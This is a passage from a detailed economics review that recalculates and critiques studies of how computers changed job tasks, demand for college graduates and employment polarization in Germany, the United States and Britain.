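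The check is less convincing for nonroutine work than for routine work. The nonroutine analytic coefficient was 0.7 in the 1960s (standard error about 0.5) and 0.9 in the 1970s (about 0.4). The 1960s estimate isn't significantly different from zero or from the 1970s estimate, so these industries may already have been moving toward analytic work. For routine work, the manual coefficient was slightly positive in the 1960s and negative in every later decade, and the cognitive coefficient went from −0.4 in the 1960s to −1.1 in the 1970s.

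Industries that buy many computers may also buy a lot of other equipment, so Autor and colleagues repeated the test with national accounts data on investment. Industries that invested more in computers per worker moved further toward interactive tasks and away from routine ones, even after adjusting for total investment and capital per worker, which had little relationship with tasks. The results are therefore less likely to reflect mechanization in general, although the estimate for analytic work was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

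### Hiring different people or changing their work

An industry can increase its analytic work by hiring more college graduates or by changing the jobs it gives workers with a given level of education. To separate the two, Autor and colleagues repeated the industry regressions separately for high school dropouts, high school graduates, people with some college and college graduates. They then divided the task change associated with computers between 1980 and 1998 into a part that occurred within these groups and a part that came from changes in the groups' sizes.

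Changes within education groups accounted for 78 percent of the shift toward interactive work and 92 percent of the shift away from routine cognitive work. They accounted for 111 percent of the shift away from routine manual work, because changes in the sizes of the groups slightly offset the decline. These shifts therefore happened mainly because people with the same level of education moved into different occupations.

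For analytic work, by contrast, only 24 percent of the shift took place within education groups, and the association with computers among high school graduates was practically zero. Autor and colleagues conclude from their results as a whole that task change came before educational upgrading rather than merely reflecting it. Their evidence supports this for interactive and routine work, but for analytic work it is also consistent with the tasks changing because the workforce became more educated.

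### Task changes within American occupations

The closest American counterpart to Spitz-Oener's test uses the 1977 and 1991 editions of the DOT. Across 470 occupations, an extra 10 percentage points of growth in computer use per decade went with a fall of 1.8 percentile points per decade in routine cognitive work. The same extra growth went with rises of 0.6 points in interactive work and 0.3 in analytic work, although the analytic estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. Adjusting for changes in each occupation's shares of women, college graduates and high school graduates made little difference.

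Although the analytic coefficient is positive, the regression predicts that analytic work fell in an occupation with average growth in computer use. The predicted fall is 0.9 points per decade with no growth in computer use and 0.4 points with average growth of about 18 percentage points per decade. Computer use would have to grow by about 31 percentage points per decade for the predicted analytic score to stop falling.

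Routine manual work showed no relationship with computers within American occupations, but it had the largest coefficient in Spitz-Oener's regression. The two measures are very different, since the American one rates finger dexterity and the German one records whether people operate or set up machines. Still, the American study doesn't confirm the German result, which needs other evidence to support it.

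The partial revision of the DOT could also exaggerate the connection with computers. Analysts concentrated on jobs they expected to have changed, and Autor and colleagues treated every other occupation as unchanged. Suppose the true routine score fell by 4 points in every occupation, regardless of computer use. If analysts revised 90 percent of the computerizing occupations and 50 percent of the others, the recorded scores would fall by an average of 3.6 points in the first group and 2 points in the second. The 1.6-point difference would look like an effect of computers.

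### Other explanations for the pattern

Causation might run in reverse, with employers buying computers for an occupation that was already becoming more analytic because its workers now had data to analyze. Routine industries adopted computers most heavily, which counts against this explanation because their initial tasks cannot be a result of later computer purchases. This doesn't rule out reverse causation in the later regressions, however, and Autor and colleagues regard computer adoption and task change as "simultaneously determined." In their model, a falling computer price leads firms to buy computers and reassign workers at the same time. The regressions can support this account, but they don't show what would happen if someone installed computers in an occupation chosen at random.

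Firms might also have reorganized and bought computers as part of the same plan. The US Labor Department's career handbook described secretaries in 1976 as people who mostly typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, it reported that many secretaries trained new staff and did research on the internet, and it attributed the change to both office automation and organizational restructuring. If computers made the restructuring worthwhile, its consequences are part of the effect of computers. If foreign competition or a new management fashion would have led firms to restructure anyway, the regressions overstate the effect of computers. The regressions include no measure of restructuring, so they cannot distinguish between these two cases.

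A link between computers and tasks can also be true by definition. If using a computer is one of four activities in the analytic category, every extra percentage point of computer use raises the analytic score by 0.25 points, almost three times Spitz-Oener's coefficient of 0.086. Her list leaves out computer use, but a milder version of the problem may remain, because people may be more likely to report "researching" once they have a computer to search with. The handbook's entry for secretaries has the same problem, since it lists learning to operate new office technology among the new duties.

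Finally, the changes in the German questionnaire could create a false link with computers if they affected office jobs more than factory jobs.

### The pencil study

The best-known doubts about measuring the effects of computers come from research on wages. In the early 1990s, Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work earned considerably more than similar people who did not, and many economists interpreted the difference as a reward for computer skills. DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested this explanation with the German survey, which also covered workers' use of other tools.

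They found a computer premium in Germany very similar to the American one. They also found higher pay among workers who used a calculator, a telephone, or a pen or pencil, and among those who worked sitting down. The table gives the premiums from a regression that includes every tool at once and adjusts for education, experience, sex and other characteristics. The figures are differences in the logarithm of hourly pay, so 0.126 means about 13 percent. The last column is Spitz-Oener's calculation from a later wave.

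| | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1998/99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
| Calculator | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Telephone | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.019 |
| Pen or pencil | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Working while sitting | 0.058 | 0.050 | n/a | 0.065 |

In 1979, pencils appeared to raise pay almost as much as computers did. Nearly everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. More likely, people in well-paid office jobs use pencils, and these jobs or the people in them differ in ways the survey does not record. If so, the same differences could also explain much of the higher pay of computer users.

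*Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, raises a similar doubt about the American figures. If the premium were a return on learning to use a computer, the average user would need training equivalent to two years of schooling. This seems unlikely for a tool that nearly half of American workers were using by 1993.

Spitz-Oener replied with the 1998/99 wave, in which the computer premium remained but the pencil premium had disappeared. Controlling for tasks, employer and occupation reduced the computer premium to about 8 percent. The published version of the reply, *Returns to pencil use revisited* (Spitz-Oener 2008), reports a premium of 8 to 15 percent.

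The disappearance of the pencil premium is less informative than it seems. In 1998/99, 92 percent of workers reported using a pencil, compared with about 60 percent in the earlier waves. Pencil use is unlikely to have grown that much while personal computers were spreading, so a change in the survey probably explains much of the jump. When almost everyone reports using a pencil, reported pencil use no longer distinguishes office workers from other workers. The premium could therefore have vanished even if DiNardo and Pischke were right about why it had existed.

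### What pencils imply for tasks

Part of the criticism does not apply to Spitz-Oener's task regression. DiNardo and Pischke compared people at one point in time, and the computer users among them may always have been abler or had better jobs. The task regression compares changes, so a permanent difference between clerks and mechanics does not affect the result. The regression also does not require a wage premium for computer skills. The economist Kevin Lang has argued that computers can change the wage structure by making other skills more valuable, even if no employer pays extra for the ability to use a computer.

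But computer use may still be a proxy for something else. Computers may have spread fastest in occupations that were changing for other reasons, just as pencils were most common in jobs that paid well for other reasons. Comparing changes instead of levels does not solve this problem.

As a check, Spitz-Oener replaced the growth of computer use in her regression with the growth of pencil use. She expected pencils neither to replace nor to complement any kind of task, so the coefficients should have been close to zero. Those for analytic and routine manual work were close to zero, at 0.025 and 0.074. But an extra percentage point of pencil use was associated with a rise of 0.913 points in routine cognitive work, and with falls of 0.112 in interactive and 0.320 in nonroutine manual work. These last three coefficients are highly significant.

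Spitz-Oener interprets the difference between the pencil and computer results as evidence for the task model. Computer use was associated with more analytic and interactive work and less routine work, and pencil use did not show this pattern. This counts against the idea that any office tool would have given the same results. Yet the pencil coefficient for routine cognitive work is almost three times as large as the computer coefficient and has the opposite sign. Unless using pencils increases routine cognitive work such as bookkeeping, the regression can produce a large and statistically significant result for a tool that had no effect on job tasks.

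The odd survey answers may be the reason. If nearly every occupation reached close to 100 percent pencil use, the largest increases must have come in occupations where few people had previously reported using pencils. Spitz-Oener notes that pencil users in 1979 were typically office workers, technicians and sales clerks, while by 1998/99 they were more often mechanics, electricians, masons or nurses. The pencil regression may therefore be comparing manual and care work with office work. If so, it is a poor test of the computer results, though it also shows how easily a change in survey answers can look like an effect of technology.

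### Comparisons across countries and the arrival of broadband

Guy Michaels, Ashwini Natraj and John Van Reenen (2014), in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?*, compared industries in the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1980 to 2004. In industries where information and communication technology grew faster, demand shifted from workers with a mid-level education to highly educated ones. The pattern held across countries with different school systems and wage-setting rules, which makes a purely German or American explanation less likely. But the study measures education and pay rather than what people did at work, and firms chose how much technology to buy.

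A more convincing test needs some firms to get a technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their own plans. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad (2015) study such a case in Norway. A public program extended broadband access across the country, but limited funding meant some areas had to wait. The researchers could therefore compare firms in areas that got access early with firms in areas that got it late.

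Broadband improved the productivity and labor market outcomes of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. The researchers also found what they call suggestive evidence that it complemented skilled workers in nonroutine abstract tasks and replaced unskilled workers in routine tasks. Reverse causation is a much smaller concern here than in the German and American regressions, because a firm's own tasks did not determine when broadband reached its area. Reorganization is also less of a problem. If firms reorganized because broadband had arrived, that is part of broadband's effect, and a nationwide management fashion would have affected both groups of firms.

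The Norwegian study still depends on the assumption that areas that got internet access early would otherwise have developed in the same way as those that got it late. It also concerns the internet in the 2000s, when most offices already had computers. The study makes the mechanism that Spitz-Oener proposed more credible, but it can't show how much of the change in West German work between 1979 and 1999 came from computers.

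## Converting task changes into demand for educated workers

Task scores have no natural unit, so economists can't infer from a ten-point rise in analytic work alone how many more graduates employers need. They usually estimate this with a fixed-coefficient model. They measure how the share of graduates varies with task scores across occupations at one date, then assume that an occupation whose tasks change will need the same share of graduates as occupations that already had those tasks.

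### The fixed-coefficient method

The researcher begins with a regression across occupations in a base year:

graduate share = constant + π₁ × analytic score + π₂ × interactive score + π₃ × routine cognitive score + π₄ × routine manual score + unexplained part

Each coefficient π is the difference in the graduate share, in percentage points, that goes with one extra point on that task score. The researcher then multiplies each coefficient by the later change in the score and adds up the results:

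predicted change in graduate share = Σ (π × change in task score)

Suppose the analytic coefficient is 0.8 and the routine cognitive coefficient is −0.2. If analytic work rises by 5 points and routine cognitive work falls by 10, the predicted rise in the graduate share is 4 + 2 = 6 percentage points. If the share actually rose by 12 points, the task changes "explain" half of the rise.

Autor and colleagues estimated the coefficients near the middle of their period instead of at the beginning, using 140 industries in 1980 and 470 occupations in 1984. They also counted "college-equivalent" workers, meaning everyone with a degree plus half of those with some college.

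### Four estimates that measure different things

The best-known results differ in which task changes they count and what they compare those changes with, so they do not answer the same question.

| Estimate | Share explained | Task changes counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitz-Oener, 2004 draft | Around 50% | Within West German occupations, 1979–99 | Educational upgrading of employment |
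| Spitz-Oener, 2006 article | About 36% | Within West German occupations, 1979–99 | Educational upgrading of employment |
| Autor and colleagues, 2001 draft | 30–40% | Observed changes within US industries and occupations | Relative demand shift toward college workers, 1970–98 |
| Autor and colleagues, 2003 article | 60% | Changes predicted from US computer use, between and within occupations | Relative demand shift toward college workers, 1980–98 |

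Educational upgrading is the growth in educated workers' share of employment. A relative demand shift also takes pay into account. If college workers become more numerous and better paid at the same time, demand for them must have grown by more than their numbers. Economists calculate the shift as

demand shift = growth in relative employment + σ × growth in relative pay

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which employers cut the ratio of college to other workers when college workers' relative pay rises by 1 percent. Estimates commonly lie between 0 and 2, and Autor and colleagues treat 1.4 as the consensus estimate.

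Between 1980 and 1998, the ratio of college to other workers in the United States grew by 2.41 log points a year. (A log point is roughly 1 percent.) The published figures imply that college workers' relative pay grew by about 1 log point a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups (σ) is 1.4, relative demand for college workers grew by 2.41 + 1.4 × 1.0 = 3.81 log points a year.

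Autor and colleagues also converted the task-based prediction from percentage points into log points to compare it with this number. If the college share of employment rises from 20 to 24 percent over a decade, the ratio of college to other workers rises from 0.25 to 0.316, or about 2.3 log points a year. The table gives their results for 1980 to 1998 on this scale.

| Source of the task changes | Between occupations | Within occupations | Together |
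|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1.56 | −0.06 | 1.51 |
| Predicted from computer use | 1.39 | 0.91 | 2.29 |

The 60 percent figure is 2.29 divided by 3.81. Using the observed task changes instead gives 1.51 divided by 3.81, or 40 percent, the top of the range in the 2001 draft. Much of the apparent increase from the draft to the article may therefore come from replacing observed task changes with predicted ones.

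The effect predicted from computer use is larger than the observed effect because the computer regressions predict a rise in analytic work within occupations, while the DOT recorded a slight fall. That fall offset the effect of the decline in routine cognitive work. The 60 percent is therefore an estimate of what computers would have done if nothing else had changed tasks, not the share of demand that recorded task changes explain. Autor and colleagues call the exercise "primarily illustrative" because firms choose computers and tasks together.

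In the article's abstract, the 60 percent figure covers 1970 to 1998, but the calculation behind it starts in 1980. For the longer period, Autor and colleagues could count only shifts between occupations. On that measure, computers explain 20 to 25 percent of the growth in demand.

The choice of σ matters nearly as much. The same 2.29 is 95 percent of the demand shift if σ is 0 and 52 percent if σ is 2. A σ of 0 is unrealistic, though it is consistent with the fixed-coefficient model, which assumes that firms never substitute one kind of worker for the other.

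The American numbers can also be roughly compared with Spitz-Oener's by counting only changes within occupations and measuring them against employment growth alone. Computer-predicted changes then explain 0.91 of 2.41 log points, or 38 percent, close to her 36 percent. But the observed changes explain none of the growth. That zero is too low if the DOT, which was only partially revised, missed a real shift toward analytic work, as it may have. Still, the estimates for the two countries agree only when the predicted changes are used.

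### Recalculating the German draft

The tables in the 2004 draft contain everything needed to repeat Spitz-Oener's calculation. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Task category | Coefficient | Change within occupations, points per decade | Predicted change in graduate share, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 1.321 | 4.242 | 5.60 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 1.322 | 10.705 | 14.15 |
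| Routine cognitive | −0.061 | −8.965 | 0.55 |
| Routine manual | −0.206 | −7.305 | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 21.8 |

The actual rise was 4.25 percentage points, so the prediction from the printed numbers is about five times the actual change. Dividing the prediction by ten gives 2.18 percentage points, or 51 percent of the actual rise, and only this scaling reproduces the percentages in the draft.

A mismatch of units could explain the factor of ten. If the task changes entered the calculation per year and the graduate share per decade, the result would be exactly 51 percent. The draft may instead print the coefficients at ten times their true size, but this seems less likely. The true analytic coefficient would then be 0.13, so an occupation whose members performed half of all analytic activities would have only 7 percentage points more graduates than an otherwise similar occupation whose members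 performed none. With the printed coefficient the gap is 66 points, which is more plausible for occupations such as engineers and packers.

The draft's index of skill requirements also rises far more than the graduate share. Taken literally, the numbers imply that the demands of West German jobs rose faster than the education of the people in them, the opposite of over-education. They also imply that the graduate share rose by about 41 percentage points over 19 years. That cannot be right, because Dustmann and colleagues put the share of West German workers with a degree at only 14.8 percent in 2004.

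These calculations all use the draft's figures, and an inconsistency in its tables is not evidence of one in the published article. But the inconsistency does remove the reason for quoting "around 50 percent" as a second, independent estimate.

Interactive tasks account for 65 percent of the total prediction, and the changes in the German questionnaire affected them more than other tasks. Among the items that Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann compared, leaving out the suspect question on consulting reduces the rise in interactive work by about 30 percent. If the same reduction applied to Spitz-Oener's score, the prediction would fall from 21.8 to 17.6 points, and the draft's 51 percent would fall to 41 percent.

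The questionnaire can't be the whole problem, though. Analytic work alone predicts a 5.6-point rise in the graduate share, which is more than the actual rise. The disputed fall in routine cognitive work hardly matters here. Its coefficient is close to zero, so if the fall never happened, the predicted rise would be only half a point smaller.

### What the coefficients assume

The method assumes that the link between tasks and education is constant, which is doubtful when a task spreads to new kinds of workers. In 1979, the average West German worker reported very little interactive work, and many of those who did a lot of it may have been managers or teachers. By 1999, a mechanic might also advise customers. The mechanic would report the same task as a lawyer but wouldn't need a degree. As more mechanics report it, the coefficient on interactive work should fall, and the base-year value will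 predict too many graduates.

Researchers can check this by re-estimating the coefficients with data from the end of the period. If the coefficient on interactive tasks had fallen from 1.3 to 0.6, the estimated contribution of those tasks would fall by more than half. A result is more credible if it holds with both sets of coefficients.

The coefficients also describe who holds each job, which is not the same as whom employers need. Lawyers do a lot of analytic work, and the law requires them to have a degree. The regression attributes their degrees to the analytic work, so it predicts that a clerk who takes on more analysis will need a degree too. Where graduates choose an occupation for its prestige, the regression also counts their preference as employers' demand.

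Demand for degrees also differs from demand for ability. *Equalizer or amplifier* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) summarizes recent evidence that suggests computers increased inequality across education levels but reduced it across levels of cognitive ability. A model with one measure of skill would have trouble describing both effects.

Ignoring changes in task prices, by contrast, makes the estimated shift in demand too small. Suppose employers would have raised nonroutine work by 10 points at constant pay, but its relative price rises, so they raise it by only 7. A researcher who measures the shift from the observed change would estimate 7 points instead of 10. Autor and colleagues make this point about their own results.

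The assumption most relevant to over-education is that task changes cause the hiring of graduates. Suppose universities produce so many graduates that employers replace a tenth of an occupation's workers with them, although the work has not changed. The graduates then find more analysis to do, and each scores 30 points higher than the previous worker, which raises the occupation's analytic score by 3 points. With the draft's coefficient of 1.321, the method predicts a rise of 4 percentage points in the graduate share. It therefore attributes 40 percent of the actual 10-point rise to task changes, even though the supply of graduates caused all of it.

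Newly hired graduates could raise the score simply by being graduates. Spitz-Oener partly addresses this problem with a check within groups of workers who have the same occupation and education. A stricter calculation would use only task changes within such groups. In the American data, this would preserve most of the computer-related shift toward interactive work but only about a quarter of the shift toward analytic work.

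Newer studies replace fixed coefficients with models in which workers respond to changes in pay. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model workers who have several kinds of skill, choose occupations and learn on the job, and whose productivity depends on how well their skills match the tasks. In such a model, higher pay for analytic work can attract people who would otherwise have done other work, a response that fixed coefficients rule out.

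In *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues use workers' moves between jobs to infer how the productivity of different skills grew. One of their examples is the IBM Selectric, an electric typewriter from 1961 that jammed less than older machines. A secretary who used one might type more pages or spend the time saved on planning. If she spent it on planning, her typing score would fall even though her typing had become more productive, so a change in tasks does not directly measure how technology affected a skill. Models like this avoid some of the faults of the older method, but their results depend on more assumptions about how people choose jobs.

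### Over-education reconsidered

In a talk on the same research, Spitz-Oener took the rising requirements within occupations as a sign of technology rather than over-education. Her estimate is good evidence that over-education is not the whole explanation, provided that newly hired graduates did not bring the new tasks with them, but it doesn't measure how much over-education there was. The 64 percent that the 2006 article leaves unexplained includes employment moving into occupations that had always hired graduates, such as medicine or engineering, which is also a form of demand. It may also include graduates doing unchanged jobs, but the calculation cannot separate the two.

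Her data also end in 1999, just before the relationship between graduates and jobs seems to have changed in the United States. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that demand for cognitive tasks grew strongly until about 2000 and then declined. They define cognitive occupations as managerial, professional and technical ones.

They used the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment, to separate supply from demand. They first calculated how employment in cognitive occupations would have changed if only the population's education, age and sex had changed. Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 10 percent of other people work in these occupations. If graduates rise from 30 to 40 percent of the population, the share of the population working in these occupations should rise from 25 to 30 percent. If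 it stays at 25 percent, something has offset the extra supply.

From 1980 to 2000, employment in cognitive occupations grew faster than this supply index. After 2000 the index kept rising at a similar rate, but employment stalled. The pattern was much the same for 2000 to 2007 as for 2000 to 2010, so the financial crisis did not cause it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had already noted in passing that growth in the best-paid occupations had faded.

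Beaudry and colleagues gave each occupation a cognitive score based on its DOT ratings for mathematics and for direction, control and planning. The average score of college graduates' occupations rose from the early 1980s until about 2000, then fell. In the 2000s, college graduates shifted toward clerical, production and service jobs, and their occupations involved more manual work than at any earlier point in the data. The employment rate of high school graduates rose relative to that of college graduates before 2000 and fell afterward. Beaudry and colleagues conclude that college graduates moved down the occupational ladder, where a degree helped them win jobs such as barista or clerk, and pushed less educated people further down or out of work.

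### Why demand might rise and then fall

Their explanation is that cognitive work builds something lasting. When a firm adopts computers, managers and engineers design new systems and procedures, which Beaudry and colleagues call organizational capital. The stock changes according to

change in stock = cognitive work − δ × existing stock

where δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Suppose δ is 10 percent and a firm begins with a stock of 100, so it needs 10 units of cognitive work a year to maintain it. Computers make a stock of 150 worthwhile, and the firm adds 5 units a year for ten years. It needs 15 units of work at the beginning of this period and almost 20 at the end, because it must also maintain what it has built. Once the stock reaches 150, it needs only 15. Demand ends up higher than before computers, but a quarter below its peak.

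In this account, a single technology causes both the boom and the decline without ever becoming less productive. Beaudry and colleagues accept that other explanations would fit the same data, including a newer technology that replaces cognitive work. They regard the reversal, which doesn't depend on the model, as the more important finding.

### How secure the reversal is

The supply index assumes that additional graduates resemble earlier ones. If colleges expanded by admitting weaker students, fewer of the new graduates would have entered cognitive occupations even with constant demand. Beaudry and colleagues recalculated the index using differences between states in how education and occupations had changed, and the results were very similar. This helps answer the objection because it uses the actual response to a growing number of graduates. But states with a boom in professional jobs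 may also attract graduates, which would exaggerate the effect of supply.

The survey also changed its occupation codes in 2003, and the share of graduates in routine occupations jumped that year. Beaudry and colleagues concede that the new codes may account for the jump. The trend continued after 2003, when the codes were consistent, so the recoding does not explain the whole trend.

A more serious limitation is that the DOT scores are fixed for each occupation. The falling index shows that graduates moved to occupations with lower scores, but they may not have done less analytic work. If a clerical job became more demanding after 2000, a graduate who took it might be doing work that managers once did. Spitz-Oener's survey recorded this kind of change within occupations before 1999. To settle whether graduates were overqualified, researchers would need to know what those clerks did at both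 dates.

Later evidence on changes within occupations is mixed. Freeman and colleagues compared American survey answers for 2005 to 2015 and found evidence in both directions, while Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann's German scores for analytic work were still rising in 2005/06. Despite that rise, demand for graduates could still have fallen relative to their growing number.

The American reversal also shows a weakness of fixed coefficients. If graduates take clerical jobs because better ones are scarce, the graduate share of clerical employment rises without any change in clerical tasks. Coefficients estimated from data after 2000 would then show a weaker link between analytic work and degrees. Applying them to the 1980s would make task changes appear to explain less of that decade's rise in education.

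## Explaining which occupations grew and shrank

The routine-task model also predicts that occupations consisting largely of routine tasks will lose workers as computers take over those tasks. Economists test this by scoring how routine each occupation was before computers spread and comparing that score with the later change in the occupation's share of employment. They also rank occupations, usually by pay, to see whether the losses fall at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. Many expect job polarization, in which the middle's share of employment shrinks and the shares at both ends grow.

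Spitz-Oener's 2004 draft does not show this pattern for West Germany. She ranked occupations by an index of their 1979 skill requirements and divided them into quartiles.

| Skill requirements in 1979 | Employment share, 1979 | Employment share, 1998/99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quartile | 26.9% | 22.4% | −4.5 |
| Second quartile | 18.4% | 14.0% | −4.4 |
| Third quartile | 32.2% | 35.6% | +3.4 |
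| Highest quartile | 22.4% | 28.0% | +5.6 |

The two lower quartiles shrank and the two upper ones grew, which is upgrading, not polarization. Yet other economists, including Senftleben-König and Wielandt (2014) in *The Polarization of Employment in German Local Labor Markets*, cite Spitz-Oener's 2006 article as evidence that German employment polarized.

The choice of ranking could account for the conflict. An index of skill requirements tends to place machine operators near the bottom, while a ranking by pay would place many of them in the middle, so their decline would look like upgrading under the first and polarization under the second. Timing could also matter, because strong upgrading in the 1980s could hide later polarization in a comparison of 1979 with 1999. Black and Spitz-Oener (2007), in *Explaining Women's Success*, place German polarization in the 1990s, and Antonczyk, DeLeire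 and Fitzenberger (2010) find employment trends consistent with polarization only from that decade. Quartiles are also wide enough to hide growth in the lowest-ranked jobs. If the lowest tenth of jobs gained 1 point and the rest of the lowest quartile lost 5.5, the table would show only the net loss of 4.5.

### Why the middle should shrink

In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, Goos and Manning (2004) examined where routine jobs fall in the pay distribution, which Autor and colleagues had not done. They assigned American workers in 1983 the 1977 DOT ratings for their occupations and split the workers into thirds by pay. The table shows the percentage of workers in each third whose occupation scored above average on each kind of task.

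| Task category | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 17% | 48% | 88% |
| Nonroutine interactive | 3% | 14% | 59% |
| Routine cognitive | 37% | 63% | 43% |
| Routine manual | 28% | 58% | 35% |
| Nonroutine manual | 49% | 33% | 31% |

Both kinds of routine work are most common in middle-wage jobs. Bookkeeping and skilled factory work require precision, so they were never the worst-paid jobs. Low-paid work such as shelf filling relies on coordination that is easy for people but very hard for machines.

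The concentration is only moderate, however. Suppose computers eliminate 20 percent of the jobs with above-average routine cognitive scores. The lowest-paid third then loses about 7 of every 100 jobs, the middle third about 13 and the highest-paid third about 9. The middle's share of the remaining jobs falls from 33.3 to 32.2 percent. The number of low-paid jobs falls even though their share rises, so a large increase in their number would need some further cause.

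The prediction also depends on the country. Senftleben-König and Wielandt found that in West Germany in 1979, nonroutine cognitive tasks were mostly in well-paid occupations, but both routine and nonroutine manual tasks were mainly done by less-skilled workers. A decline in routine work there would remove many jobs near the bottom, and the result could resemble the pattern across Spitz-Oener's quartiles more than a loss of jobs in the middle.

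### Britain from the 1970s to the 1990s

For their main study, Goos and Manning took employment data from the British Labour Force Survey and employer-reported pay from the New Earnings Survey. They ranked about 370 occupations by median wage in 1979 and grouped them into tenths of the workforce. By 1999, employment had grown strongly in the two best-paid tenths and slightly in the lowest-paid tenth, and had fallen in the middle.

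They summarized the pattern with a curve:

change in log employment = constant − 4.54 × log wage + 2.11 × (log wage)²

The coefficient on the squared term is positive, which makes the curve U-shaped, so predicted growth first falls and then rises as pay increases. About 53 percent of workers were in occupations on the falling part of the curve. The simple version of skill-biased technical change predicts that growth rises with pay across the whole pay range.

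Much of the new low-paid work was part-time. When Goos and Manning counted hours instead of people, the U-shaped curve remained, but only 28 percent of workers were on its falling side. The curve is also shallower, but still U-shaped, if the ranking uses wages at the end of the period.

The occupations that grew fastest included care assistants, who increased from about 104,000 to 539,000, and software engineers, from 34,000 to 172,000. Most of those that shrank fastest were manual jobs in mining and manufacturing, and some fit the theory better than others. The number of people who set up and operated grinding machines fell by 86 percent, as one might expect if machines could be programmed to do the work. The number of coal-face workers fell by 93 percent, but they had been among the best-paid workers in Britain, and computers are unlikely to have caused the mines to close.

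Growth in the lowest-paid occupations was also modest. Goos and Manning's figures imply that the ten lowest-paid occupations of considerable size employed 10.5 percent of workers in 1979 and 10.8 percent in 1999. The number of cleaners fell by 24 percent, even though cleaning is a standard example of nonroutine manual work. The number of checkout operators nearly doubled, though much of their work follows set procedures. A routine score therefore predicts the overall pattern of employment change better than it predicts whether a particular low-paid occupation grew or shrank.

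### Changes within industries and between them

Technology should reduce routine jobs inside each industry, while the decline of manufacturing reduces factory jobs even if every factory keeps the same mix of workers. Goos and Manning separated these two effects for 1979 to 1999. The figures are percentage points of total employment.

| Occupation group | Total change | Within industries | Between industries |
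|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and administrators | +5.6 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| Professionals | +3.7 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| Associate professionals and technicians | +4.5 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Craft workers | −7.9 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| Plant and machine operatives | −5.2 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Clerical workers | −2.1 | −5.4 | +3.3 |
| Personal and protective services | +3.5 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Sales workers | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
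| Other occupations, mainly low-skilled manual | −3.4 | −3.6 | +0.2 |

The clerical figures are the best evidence for the routine-task model, because industries cut back on clerks even as employment moved toward the service industries that use many of them. In the New Earnings Survey, clerks' total share of employment rose slightly, but their share within industries fell. The evidence from factory jobs is weaker, since nearly three quarters of the operatives' decline came from employment shifting between industries, which foreign competition could have caused. Goos and Manning prefer an older explanation from the economist William Baumol, in which productivity grows faster in manufacturing than in services, so services need a growing share of the workforce.

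Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) extended this work to 16 Western European countries in *Explaining job polarization*. They found polarization throughout the region between 1993 and 2010, and built a model in which firms can replace workers in routine occupations with machines or move their tasks abroad. The model explains much of the polarization and of its split into changes within and between industries.

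In an earlier version of the paper, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011) found that routinization mattered most, while offshoring also contributed and changes in wage-setting institutions explained little. They also found that shifts in product demand reduced the effect of technology. This can happen when automation makes a product cheaper and customers buy more of it, so the industry keeps some of the routine workers it would otherwise have cut.

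### Comparing local labor markets

In national figures, the effects of computers are hard to separate from those of other changes in the same period. Autor and Dorn therefore compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, in the study that introduced their measure of routine task intensity. Zones that had specialized in routine work were more exposed to computers because they had more work that computers could take over.

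Their model can also explain why low-paid jobs grow in number. Machines displace less-educated workers from routine goods production, and these workers move into services such as cleaning, catering and personal care. If people want more services as goods become cheaper, demand for these workers rises along with their supply. Autor and Dorn found that service occupations grew more in the zones with the most routine work, and accounted for almost all the employment growth at the low end of the American pay distribution.

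Senftleben-König and Wielandt ran a similar test on 204 West German labor markets from 1979 to 2006. They classified the third of occupations with the highest routine scores in 1979 as routine-intensive and calculated the share of each region's workers in those occupations. The share averaged 42 percent and was 7.4 percentage points higher in regions at the 85th percentile than in regions at the 15th.

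They then regressed the change in each region's share of personal service jobs on its 1979 routine share. The coefficient of 0.107 implies that a region with a routine share 7.4 points higher than another's would see its service share grow by 0.8 points more. The average increase across regions was 2.2 points. Adding controls for the shares of manufacturing, foreign workers, women and graduates left the estimate almost unchanged but less precise. The manufacturing control matters because regions with many factories would also be more exposed to foreign competition, which the regression does not measure directly.

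The effect on services came entirely from women. Men in regions with many routine jobs instead moved toward construction relative to men elsewhere, although construction was shrinking nationally.

The link to computers is weak. The same 7.4-point gap predicts only 1.1 points more growth in computer use, while computer use rose by about 70 points almost everywhere. Computers might still have had a larger effect where there was more routine work to replace.

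National changes by occupation group also fit the theory poorly. The table shows the share of each group's 1979 tasks that Senftleben-König and Wielandt classified as routine or nonroutine manual, followed by the group's share of employment.

| Occupation group | Routine tasks | Nonroutine manual tasks | Employment share, 1979 | Change to 2006, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 39% | 17% | 11.4% | +2.0 |
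| Clerical and sales | 84% | 3% | 23.8% | +5.0 |
| Production | 55% | 33% | 35.4% | −5.5 |
| Construction | 39% | 48% | 11.8% | −4.7 |
| Personal services | 35% | 51% | 17.7% | +3.2 |

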